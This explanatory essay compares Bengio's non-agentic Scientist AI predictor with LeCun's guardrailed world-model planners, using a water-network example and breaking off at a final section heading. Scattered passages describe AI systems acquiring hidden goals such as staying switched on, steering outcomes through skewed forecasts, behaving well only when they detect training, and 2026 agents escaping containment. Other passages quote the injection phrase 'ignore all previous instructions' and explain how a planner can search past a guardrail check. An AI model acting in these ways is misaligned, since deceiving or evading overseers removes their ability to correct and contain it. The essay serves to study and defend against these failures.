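# Whether AI Safety Effort Belongs in the World Model or in the Planner and Its Deployment

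## The predictive model, the planner and the people who connect them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what state the world is in, or how it would change after a given action. On its own, it only makes predictions. A planner tries candidate actions in the world model and picks those with the lowest score, a number that rises as the predicted result gets worse. Connecting the two to equipment that carries out the chosen actions produces an agent, a system that pursues a goal in the world.

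Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for deep learning, now lead organisations that build world models, and both promise safer systems than today's. Bengio puts his safety effort mainly into a predictive model with no goals of its own, while LeCun puts his into a planner whose objectives include safety. Someone can add a planner to a predictive model long after its training, so it matters how much protection each part can give.

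### The parts, in one small example

Suppose a city loses much of its drinking water through cracked pipes. Lowering the pressure at night reduces the leaks, but lowering it too far can let dirty groundwater seep in through the same cracks. The water company trains a world model on its years of sensor readings and repair logs.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out LeCun's design, in which a world model estimates facts about the present that the sensors miss, such as the pressure in a street without a gauge. It also predicts plausible future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions. Because the future is uncertain, the model has to be able to represent several outcomes.

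In Bengio's version, users instead query a predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. The predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, an example from *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio does this work. The water company would enter a statement such as "groundwater will contaminate the network this month", together with the context that night pressure falls by 20%. The answer is written Q(y | x), the predictor's probability that statement y is true given context x. A planner can use either kind of model, as long as it can compare the consequences of different actions.

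The model has to cover people as well as pipes and pumps. Residents who hear of a pressure cut may fill their bathtubs the evening before, causing demand to jump. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model meant to foresee harm must include both the social and the physical world, because an AI's actions have unforeseen consequences for both.

Now the planner. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divided its cost into two parts. A task objective measures the distance to the goal. Guardrail objectives are fixed safety terms, which the planner minimizes together with the task objective. If s(a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a, the planner looks for the action that makes

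C_task(s(a)) + C_guard(s(a))

as small as possible. Suppose the company wants to cut leakage by 25%. It charges one point for each percentage point by which a plan falls short, and two points for each percentage point of contamination risk. With invented predictions for three plans, the sums come out like this:

| Cut in night pressure | Predicted fall in leakage | Predicted chance of contamination | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
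| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 15 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 19% | 0.5% | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 30% | 27% | 4% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

On task cost alone, the planner would choose the 30% cut. With the guardrail objective, it narrowly chooses the 20% cut. If that objective added one point per percentage point of risk instead of two, the planner would choose the 30% cut again, at a total cost of 4 points against 6.5 for the 20% cut.

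A guardrail check is a separate test that blocks an action or an answer when the predicted harm passes a threshold. If the company sets the threshold at a 1% chance of contamination, the check blocks the 30% cut however much water it would save. The check doesn't trade safety against the task, but it relies on the same world model for its contamination figure unless somebody builds a second model.

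The remaining part is the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model. The company's scaffold might be a few hundred lines that read the gauges, send queries to the model, run the planner and the check, and pass the chosen setting to the valves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the code that coordinates calls to its predictor, and possibly to other tools, and places its guardrail check in that code.

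### The loop that makes it an agent

So far an engineer could read the table, think it over and turn the valves by hand. The company could also leave the job to the scaffold, which would then do the following every night:

1. Send the model the current readings and the leakage target, and find the action that would bring the target closer.
2. Carry out that action by sending a command to the valves.
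3. Record what happened (leakage fell by 14%, say, and not by the predicted 19%).
4. Put the record into the next query and start again.

Bengio's team described this loop when it first proposed a scientist AI, its name for an AI that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists the loop among the ways a user could misuse such an AI. Another is to ask it for dangerous knowledge, such as the design of a bioweapon. To build the loop, a user writes a system that repeatedly asks the AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carries out the answers through external scaffolding. Feeding in new observations could also give the system situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Bengio and colleagues add that a user might do all this inadvertently. A water company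 that automated a nightly chore to spare its staff would be an example.

Their version differs from the water company's only in which part of the system searches for a plan. A model asked what a capable agent would do has to work out a good plan in order to predict the agent. A planner that runs through candidate actions does the searching itself and needs the model only to predict what would happen after each one. Either way, the output is an action chosen because it serves a goal.

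LeCun's architecture normally runs the same loop. In the episode that Meta AI describes, the planner finds the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, outputs the first action, and can then repeat the procedure. Control engineers call this method model-predictive control. Bengio's team treats the loop as a hazard to guard against, whereas LeCun includes a world model in order to run it.

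How much does the loop change? Bengio and colleagues define agency in their 2025 paper by three properties, each a matter of degree:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which includes reasoning.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change things. A person with locked-in syndrome has none on this definition, however intelligent that person may be.
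- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that puts double weight on one of its classes does.

The water model on its own has plenty of intelligence, at least about water, but its only action is to output a prediction, and it ranks no outcome above another. The loop adds affordances through the valves, and a direction through the leakage target written into the query or the cost function. It also adds some intelligence, since a search over thousands of plans can find one that no engineer would have thought to ask about, and each night's record provides new information.

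None of this requires changing the model. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness needs a persistent state that tracks which goal the system is pursuing. The predictor they specify in the 2026 paper has no such state, because each answer depends only on the current query. But a text file in the scaffold, holding the target and the log of past nights, can serve as that state. Similarly, a language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goals by the 2025 definition, yet a scaffold can write a goal into its input, and the model then outputs what a person with that goal would plausibly have written.

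Agency in this sense comes in degrees, so a human in the loop reduces it without necessarily removing it. An engineer who studies every proposed setting and rejects some of them limits the affordances a good deal, but one who approves every setting without checking it hardly limits them at all.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss of control. In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues claimed more cautiously that removing one substantially reduces the risks. Scientist AI removes goal-directedness and sharply limits affordances, but the loop puts both back.

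### Two meanings of "non-agentic"

Bengio's team calls its design non-agentic, which could mean that training gave the model no goals or that nobody is using it to pursue one. The first claim can still be true of the water model after an employee finishes a script that makes the second false. An inspector could check the first by studying the training process and testing the model's answers, but checking the second would require knowing who has access to the model and what each of them has built around it.

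In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. Their safety argument is about avoiding the latter, including goals that might arise inside the predictor during training. It leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the predictor. This exclusion is large, but the paper states it clearly, and the abstract says that the guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system.

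LawZero does not intend to keep its predictor unconnected for good, either. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, says that separate, auditable code will handle actions such as searching or using tools, and that agentic extensions are a direction of LawZero's current research. LawZero aims to move agency out of the model's weights, where nobody can read it, and into code that people can inspect. This is sensible for LawZero's own systems, but an outsider who obtains a copy of the model could write a different scaffold.

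A predictive model can also shift outcomes towards its own preference without a planner. If training had somehow given the water model a preference for high pressure, and the company used it only to answer questions, the model could overstate the risk of contamination every time. Engineers who trusted it would then keep the pressure up, even with no valve under automatic control.

### Three places for effort, and two camps

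Safety work can therefore go to three places. The first is the world model, which should be honest and calibrated. A predictor is honest if it reports the best probability given the evidence, regardless of what effects its answer will have. It is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, a pipe should burst on about one in twenty of the nights when the water model gives a 5% chance of it. The second place is the planner and its deployment, including the guardrail objectives in the planner's cost function and the guardrail checks on what it proposes. The third is access control, the technical and legal limits on who can use, copy or modify a model and connect it to tools. Bengio and colleagues asked for work beyond the model from the start. They wrote in 2025 that technical solutions alone could not mitigate the risk of someone turning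 a scientist AI into an agent, and also called for legislation, regulatory frameworks and international treaties.

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and LawZero now lists a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. Its central project is the predictor, and its safety case rests mainly on a training process that never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio's team foresees the predictor's main uses as helping scientists with research, checking the actions that other companies' agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. Agents that need such checks are already in use. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post on that year's security incidents, Bengio describes agents that escaped their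 containment and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he was seeking funds at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before the company launched. AMI Labs builds world models from cameras and other sensors for uses such as robotics, healthcare and the control of industrial processes. Controlling a city's water supply would be a similar use. The company wants agents to predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI: the system acts by minimizing explicit costs, which include safety terms. He reads the incidents of 2026 as engineering failures. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), Forlini reported that he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've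 been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them.

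## Training the world model to be honest

Bengio's team thinks that the usual way of training a language model produces hidden goals. Developers first train the model to continue text that people wrote, and a model that imitates people well may also pick up their aims, including the wish to keep existing. Developers then reward the answers that human raters prefer, which favours flattery. More generally, any training signal that depends on what happens after the model answers will favour answers that steer events. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by changing the training data, the training target and the feedback allowed in training.

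### Recording who said what

The design begins by rewriting the training text, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Software classifies direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts. It rewrites everything else as a claim or remark by a source, with the author, place and date attached. In one of their examples, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would contain the true statement that the society wrote this in 2025. Similarly, the greeting "Hello!" becomes the statement that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!".

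This rewriting is meant to prevent imitation. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I don't want to be switched off" learns to produce such sentences. The predictor would instead train on the fact that a character in a particular novel said it, and would have to account for that fact. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. The rewriting should also make instructions that an attacker hides in a document less effective, since "ignore all previous instructions" would appear in the data only as something somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this protection to be partial, because an attacker might corrupt the sorting software.

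A model trained only on such records would represent who said what, but not who was right. So for every record in which a source asserts X, the design adds a hidden variable, "X is true", whose value nobody observed and the model has to infer. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes this and other hidden statements that might account for the record, and the predictor assigns them probabilities.

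Suppose the water company's files contain a contractor's note that the main under Mill Street is sound, and two complaints about damp cellars nearby. (The numbers here are invented.) Before reading the files, the predictor gives a 20% chance that the main is cracked, or odds of 0.25. The contractor writes "sound" for 90% of sound mains and 60% of cracked ones, so the note multiplies the odds of a crack by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Residents complain of damp five times as often above a cracked main as above a sound one, so each complaint multiplies the odds by 5. The odds become 0.25 × 2/3 × 5 × 5, or about 4.2, which is a probability of 81%. A model that imitated the files would repeat the contractor's claim that the main is sound, because no other sentence in them is about the main itself.

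Details about the sources can change the probability a lot. If the second neighbour copied the first one's complaint, the second complaint adds no evidence and the probability drops to 45%.

Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to be better explanations than false ones, because one fact can explain what many people wrote in many places, whereas a theory without that fact has to explain each remark separately. They call this an assumption and ask for tests of it. In a relevant experiment, reported in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced.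 A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model of any size preferred the truth. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the false rule was constructed differently, the largest of these models favored the correct answer 55.6% of the time. These models had no source labels or other evidence against the false rule, whereas LawZero's predictor would have both source labels and measurements to compare with the claims. Even so, the result shows that contextualization most needs to handle consistent falsehoods that many sources repeat.

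### Aiming at the posterior

Next comes the target of training. It starts from a prior, P_0, which spreads probability over possible accounts of how the world works and favours those with short descriptions. Updating the prior on the n records in the dataset D_n gives the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

the probability of statement y given context x and everything in the data. The Mill Street calculation is a tiny example. The training objective J measures how far the predictor Q is from the posterior, and it equals zero only if the two agree on every query.

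This choice removes the rater. The prior and the data fully determine the posterior, so an engineer who hopes to hear that Mill Street is fine can't change the 81%. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are sparse or the prior is bad.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a model of the whole world, so training can only approximate it. The predictor can return a probability directly, or it can average over hidden statements that the Explainer proposes, such as whether the contractor is careless. A well-trained predictor would give the same probability either way, because the training objective penalizes contradictions among its probabilities.

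In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether current language models already have this consistency, although none of them had received LawZero's training. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as reports on a claim together with each source's past accuracy. In separate calls, he asked how likely the claim was, how likely it was that a given source was careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source was careful or careless. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and puts the claim at 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its probability for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. A direct answer of 85% would leave a gap of 0.47 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

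The average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12) and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37). (Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.) The synthetic problems produced almost no gap when the records stated every number and only arithmetic remained. When the evidence was verbal and the claim depended on a chain of other claims, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors against the known truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

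That is good news for the design, since a penalty on inconsistency would at least act on something related to accuracy. It also suggests that the best existing models would gain less from the penalty than one might expect. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. GPT-6.1 Sol was still off by 0.25 log-odds on average on the questions where its answers agreed closely. Potash compared the models on only 95 items, and the test measures coherence, so it can't show whether a model has hidden goals.

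### Keeping outcomes out of the feedback

A predictor with an honest target could still learn to steer events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor whose answers influence events could do something similar if training rewards it based on how those events turn out.

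Consequence-invariant training closes this channel by requiring that no part of training reward or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. The developers fix the dataset before training begins. If they later observe what the predictor's answers led to, they may add those observations to a future predictor's training data as ordinary records, but they may not use them to reward the current predictor or to choose among its saved versions.

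The ban on choosing between versions of a model is strict by ordinary standards, since a water company with two versions would normally compare their forecasts for last month and keep the better one. But if the engineers set the pressure according to those forecasts, the comparison favours whichever version's forecasts brought about the results they predicted.

The predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers, and training teaches it to. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention in the world, written do(release q). If a published warning of a water shortage makes residents fill their bathtubs, the warning changes the chance of a shortage. The scaffold therefore looks for a probability q that remains correct once people have heard it:

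q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

There may be several such values, or none. If there are several, choosing among them gives real power over events, and the design assigns that choice to the scaffold, under criteria that people can read and audit.

The team also defines consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. Swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past alone, must make no difference to training. They prove that the posterior has this symmetry. To show what it rules out, they use a marker that moves along a line one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in this range is then accurate, so requiring accuracy alone would still let the predictor steer the marker. The symmetry requires mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions, so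 a predictor that announces 60% at −3 has to announce 40% at +3. It can't steer the marker toward +5 from everywhere, because it would have to announce more than 50% at both positions.

It could still draw the marker to 0, because a pull toward the centre is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also concede that the symmetry is hard to certify from a model's behaviour. An auditor would have to inspect the training process.

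### The safety bound

No real training run reaches the posterior, so the trained predictor will have errors, and together these might by chance make it behave as if it had a hidden goal. The central theorem limits the probability of this.

The designers first name a harmful event H. One of the paper's examples is an escape from human oversight, perhaps by copying the model's weights to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, behind a guardrail check, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss J, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities then enter the bound:

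- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random weights, before training starts.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that the probability of having a dangerous predictor at training step t is at most C_bad × R_shell. Write Pr_t for probabilities at step t, Pr_start for those before training, and B for a band. The proof takes four lines:

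Pr_t(dangerous) = Σ_B Pr_t(dangerous | B) × Pr_t(B)

≤ Σ_B C_bad × Pr_start(dangerous | B) × Pr_t(B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_B Pr_t(B)

= C_bad × R_shell

The first line splits the probability by band. The second replaces the dangerous fraction at step t with its starting value times C_bad, which by definition is at least as large. The third replaces every starting fraction with the largest one, R_shell. Since the network is always in exactly one band, the remaining probabilities sum to 1.

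If R_shell were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The algebra is sound, so the safety case depends on whether the two factors are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. R_shell is the fraction of predictors that actually make all of them. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe psychological harm to many users who began healthy. Such harm would probably take a long series of replies to each user, with the predictor wrongly passing every one as safe. They assume 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent,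 the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

The argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. Training pushes predictors toward a better match with the posterior, and no training signal singles out the dangerous ones. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it does reward.

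### One cause, many errors

Errors in a neural network are rarely independent. If a network has learned a false rule, such as that a user who makes jokes is in no danger, it will wrongly approve as safe every harmful reply to a user who jokes. If one network in a thousand learns this rule, and the rule applies to enough of the conversations, the fraction of networks that are dangerous is about 10^−3, however many turns and users the example contains.

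Bengio and colleagues answer with a more detailed bound, which counts independent deviations from the posterior instead of single errors. Ten thousand errors with one cause would count as one deviation. Picture the difference between a predictor and the posterior as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for every query. If the arrows in a band point in all directions equally often, very few of them line up with any particular direction. For d dimensions, of which m are dangerous, the fraction of arrows with at least a share v of their squared length in the dangerous dimensions is at most

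exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d.

With 1,000 dimensions, one of them dangerous, and v = 0.5, D is about 2.76 and the fraction is below 10^−599. A shared cause alone therefore doesn't defeat the argument.

The assumption about directions is much more doubtful. A network uses the same internal features for thousands of queries, so it can acquire many related errors far more easily than the same number of unrelated ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent "can collapse" if dangerous deviations lie along directions in which many networks differ and the loss hardly changes. They argue that a systematic misunderstanding would clash with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data, which would raise the loss.

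This works when the data can contradict a false rule's consequences. For example, the rule about jokes might fail on case histories of patients who hid their distress behind humour. It works less well when a false rule fits all the data, and most such rules survived training in Krestnikov's experiment.

### Two factors that nobody can compute

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad is directly computable in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how many networks in the low-loss bands, where a finished predictor would sit, are dangerous, and networks with random weights almost never fall in those bands. A stricter definition of danger adds to the problem because it counts more predictors as dangerous, which may raise R_shell.

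To test its claim that R_shell is small, the team proposes training many predictors from independent random starting points, sorting them by loss, and attacking those in a narrow band to look for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim. In a related test of C_bad, researchers would check whether gradients and other quantities that guide training predict which networks within a band are dangerous by some stand-in measure. If they do, training could move toward dangerous networks by accident.

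Finding no dangerous predictor would prove much less, as the team says. If 300 training runs produced none, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a rate of about 1%. That limit is far above 10^−20,000, but it would have the advantage of being based on measurement.

Training the world model to be honest would also require tests that reliably recognise a dangerous predictor, and one of LawZero's experiments gives some cause for worry. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, during one sentence of a text. They either switched off part of the activity or added random noise, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers also switch off part of a model's activity during training, a technique called dropout, so the researchers discuss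 whether a model could tell from its internal activity that it is being trained. A model that could tell might behave well under test and differently afterwards. LawZero's predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes such a strategy harder to sustain.

The paper's appendix gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. With unlimited computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe if using the posterior behind a guardrail check is safe. But this argument applies only in that limit, so it doesn't establish the safety of a predictor that LawZero could train on a real budget.

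### Knowledge that stays inside the network

A network may also represent something that its answers don't reveal. For example, the water model's internal activity might track contamination well, because contamination leaves faint traces in many sensors at once, while its output matches what an engineer would conclude from the main gauges. The internal activity and the output agree on most days, so training may never expose the difference, but they differ when the gauges fail. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

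Something similar happens in ordinary language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and concluded that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. However, post-training changed the answers on true and false statements about diverse facts too little for the researchers to locate a shift.

In LawZero's design, the Explainer must state in plain sentences the hidden facts an answer depends on, and the predictor assigns each one a probability that affects the result. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion would produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues expect that if a hidden agent best explained some of the data, that explanation would appear among the sampled sentences, where an auditor could read it.

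They accept that this solves only part of the problem. A network could hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, or it could contain an internal process that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They again rely on the bound for the second case, because such a process would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, and predictors that do so are supposed to be rare. Any unsolved part of eliciting latent knowledge is therefore another reason to estimate R_shell.

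### What nobody has built yet

All of this describes a design. LawZero has published no results from a trained predictor, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it. MATS's *LawZero*, a page advertising winter 2027 projects in a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, shows how early the work is. One project would test whether labelling statements with their sources reduces biased preferences when some of the data come from unreliable AI agents. Another concerns ways for a partly trained model to estimate its own uncertainty, which LawZero is studying in synthetic environments. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

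Bengio and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, researchers could retrain an existing language model with the new objective and data, and compare its honesty and accuracy with the original's. This would be cheaper than training a predictor from scratch on contextualized data, which the safety guarantees require because an existing model has already learned to imitate people. The experiment would not satisfy the theorem's conditions, but it could show whether source labels and a posterior-seeking objective help at a realistic scale.

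### Harms outside the argument

LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, which honest and well-calibrated answers can make easier.

Bengio and colleagues' definition of a dangerous predictor also excludes honest mistakes, because it measures harm by what the posterior predicts, which may differ from what happens. If the water company's data contained no sign that low pressure draws in groundwater, a predictor that rated a 30% pressure cut as safe would match the posterior perfectly. It would not count as dangerous, even if the cut made people ill. The same holds if somebody has rigged the dataset so that the posterior itself leads to harm, so the argument assumes that nobody has.

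The last exclusion concerns agents built on the predictor. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time can pass a thousand answers that are each acceptable alone but harmful together, so the theorem leaves developers to check or assume separately that the whole sequence stays within the limit. It also leaves open what happens when several predictors interact. Operators may also want to improve an agent by rewarding the model for results. If the water company retrained its predictor to favour answers that had reduced leakage, it would put outcomes back into the feedback, and the argument for a small C_bad would no longer apply.

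## What a planner does with errors in its world model

An honest world model still makes mistakes, and attaching a planner makes them matter more. Some plans score well because they are good, others because the model overrates them. The planner can't tell which are which, so the more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the top-scoring plan ranks first because of an error. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call such plans "false treasures", because the treasure exists only in the model.

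### The best-looking plan

Suppose that every plan open to the water company is truly worth 0, on a scale where higher is better. The world model estimates each plan's worth with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so an engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. A planner that picks the highest estimate gets a different result:

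| Plans compared | Apparent worth of the best-looking plan | True worth | Apparent risk of the safest-looking plan | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.2% | 5% |

The last two columns apply the same errors to a prediction of harm. Here every plan has a 5% chance of contaminating the water, and the model's errors in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. A planner that minimizes predicted risk picks the plan whose risk the model underestimates most. Among 1,000 plans, that plan appears more than 20 times safer than it is and would easily pass the company's 1% guardrail check.

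The best plan's apparent worth rises slowly with the number of plans, roughly as the square root of its logarithm, but it rises in direct proportion to the size of the errors. If the company halved the errors, the best of 1,000 plans would appear to be worth 1.6, about as much as the best of 10 did before, so on these assumptions halving the errors does as much good as cutting the search a hundredfold. Few operators would accept such a cut, since they attach a planner in order to search. This is a strong reason to spend on the world model even if somebody will connect a planner to it.

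In practice, similar plans share errors, which slows the growth. Plans unlike anything in the training data can also have far larger errors than those measured on familiar plans.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for business decisions. It defines expected disappointment as the average gap between the estimate for the chosen option and its true value. With three options of equal value, the gap is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options differ, because the chosen option is then often the best one. The gap is 0.54 if the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they lie two apart. This first published account of the curse underestimated the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

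### What Bayesian estimates can fix

Smith and Winkler also offer a remedy, which is to treat the estimates as evidence about the true values. The analyst starts with a prior for the true values μ, describes how accurate the estimates V are, and applies Bayes' rule. She then chooses the option k with the highest posterior mean, where v_i = E[μ_i | V] is the posterior mean of option i. This removes the expected disappointment, and the proof takes one line. Because k depends only on V,

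E[μ_k − v_k | V] = E[μ_k | V] − v_k = 0.

A planner's raw estimate of a plan's value is right on average if the plan was chosen in advance, but too high on average if the planner chose the plan because its estimate was the highest.

The update can also change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose true values have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate V_i whose error has standard deviation σ_i then gives a posterior mean of V_i / (1 + σ_i²). A plan close to past practice, with an estimate of 2 and σ_i of 0.5, has a posterior mean of 1.6. An untried plan with an estimate of 3 and σ_i of 2 has a posterior mean of 0.6. A planner using posterior means would therefore choose the familiar plan, even though the untried one has the higher raw estimate. If σ_i were the same for every plan, the update would not change the ranking, but it would still give the company a more realistic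 expectation of the chosen plan's value.

Bengio and colleagues make the corresponding argument about safety. Several theories often explain the data equally well, and ordinary training can produce a model that assigns all its probability to one of them. The posterior averages over them. Suppose two theories of the city's groundwater fit the company's logs equally well. For the 30% pressure cut, one predicts a 0.1% chance of contamination and the other 7.9%. The average is 4%, the figure in the company's original table, where the planner chose the 20% cut. A model that used only the first theory would have lowered the guardrail penalty for the 30% cut from 8 points to 0.2, and the planner would have chosen the 30% cut instead.

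The result holds only if the prior matches how true values vary and the analyst describes the errors correctly, including any that many plans share. In the table above, every plan was worth 0, so an analyst who assumed that true values had a spread of 1 would have halved the best of 100 estimates from 2.5 to 1.25 and still overestimated the plan by 1.25. A hierarchical prior, which infers the spread from the estimates themselves, partly fixes this problem. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many decisions, so a single plan can still go badly wrong.

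LawZero's predictor has a further problem because training only approximates the posterior. A planner will select for the approximation errors just as it selects for any others. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans will score about 0.3 higher than it would under the true posterior.

Search also undercuts the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. In the team's chatbot example, the chance of wrongly passing all 10,000 harmful replies was 10^−20,000, given independent errors with a 1% chance each. Now let a planner try 1,000 different harmful replies at each of those 10,000 turns and send any one that the predictor passes. The chance that it finds one every time is

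(1 − 0.99^1,000)^10,000,

or about 65%. The planner's cost function needn't mention harm for this to happen. It is enough that harmful replies score well on the task, perhaps by keeping users in conversation. None of this contradicts the theorem, since Bengio and colleagues exclude agentic scaffolds and adversarial queries from it. But it shows why the exclusion matters so much: training gives the predictor no reason to coordinate its errors, and a planner can do the coordinating afterwards.

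### Remedies from reinforcement learning

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act with the help of a learned model, found early that a plan can look good only because the model is wrong. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters launch fireballs. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes a setting in which the controller usually achieved a perfect score of 2,100 inside the model but did worse than random play in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that adding randomness to the learned game helped by making the game harder and its flaws harder to exploit. *World Models* (2018) reports that controllers that coped with the noisier version generally did better in the actual game. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam,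 Abel and colleagues, 2018) named the problem "planner overfitting" and reduced it by restricting the plans a planner may consider.

Several remedies from those years are still in use. One is to train an ensemble of models and compare their predictions, a cheap imitation of averaging over theories. Another is to predict only a few steps ahead, starting from situations in the real data. A third is to charge for uncertainty, so that the planner minimizes

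C(a) + λu(a),

where C(a) is the predicted cost of plan a, u(a) measures how uncertain the model is about it (for example, how much the ensemble disagrees), and λ sets the price of uncertainty.

These methods all keep the planner close to its training data. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAFER* that this gives up improvements that lie further away. If the water company's logs contained no pressure cut above 15%, a large λ would rule out the 20% cut that came out best. Qu and colleagues work on self-driving cars, where the logs show competent drivers and very few crashes, so they stage the failures in simulation. Half-trained driving agents and scripted disturbances cause accidents, and an expert system records what the driver should have done at each moment. The world model learns where mistakes lead before any planner relies on it. Their planner completed an average of 95% of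 the route in the CARLA driving simulator, more than any method they compared it with. Most water companies would need an equally good simulator to learn about contamination this way.

### An experiment on searching too long

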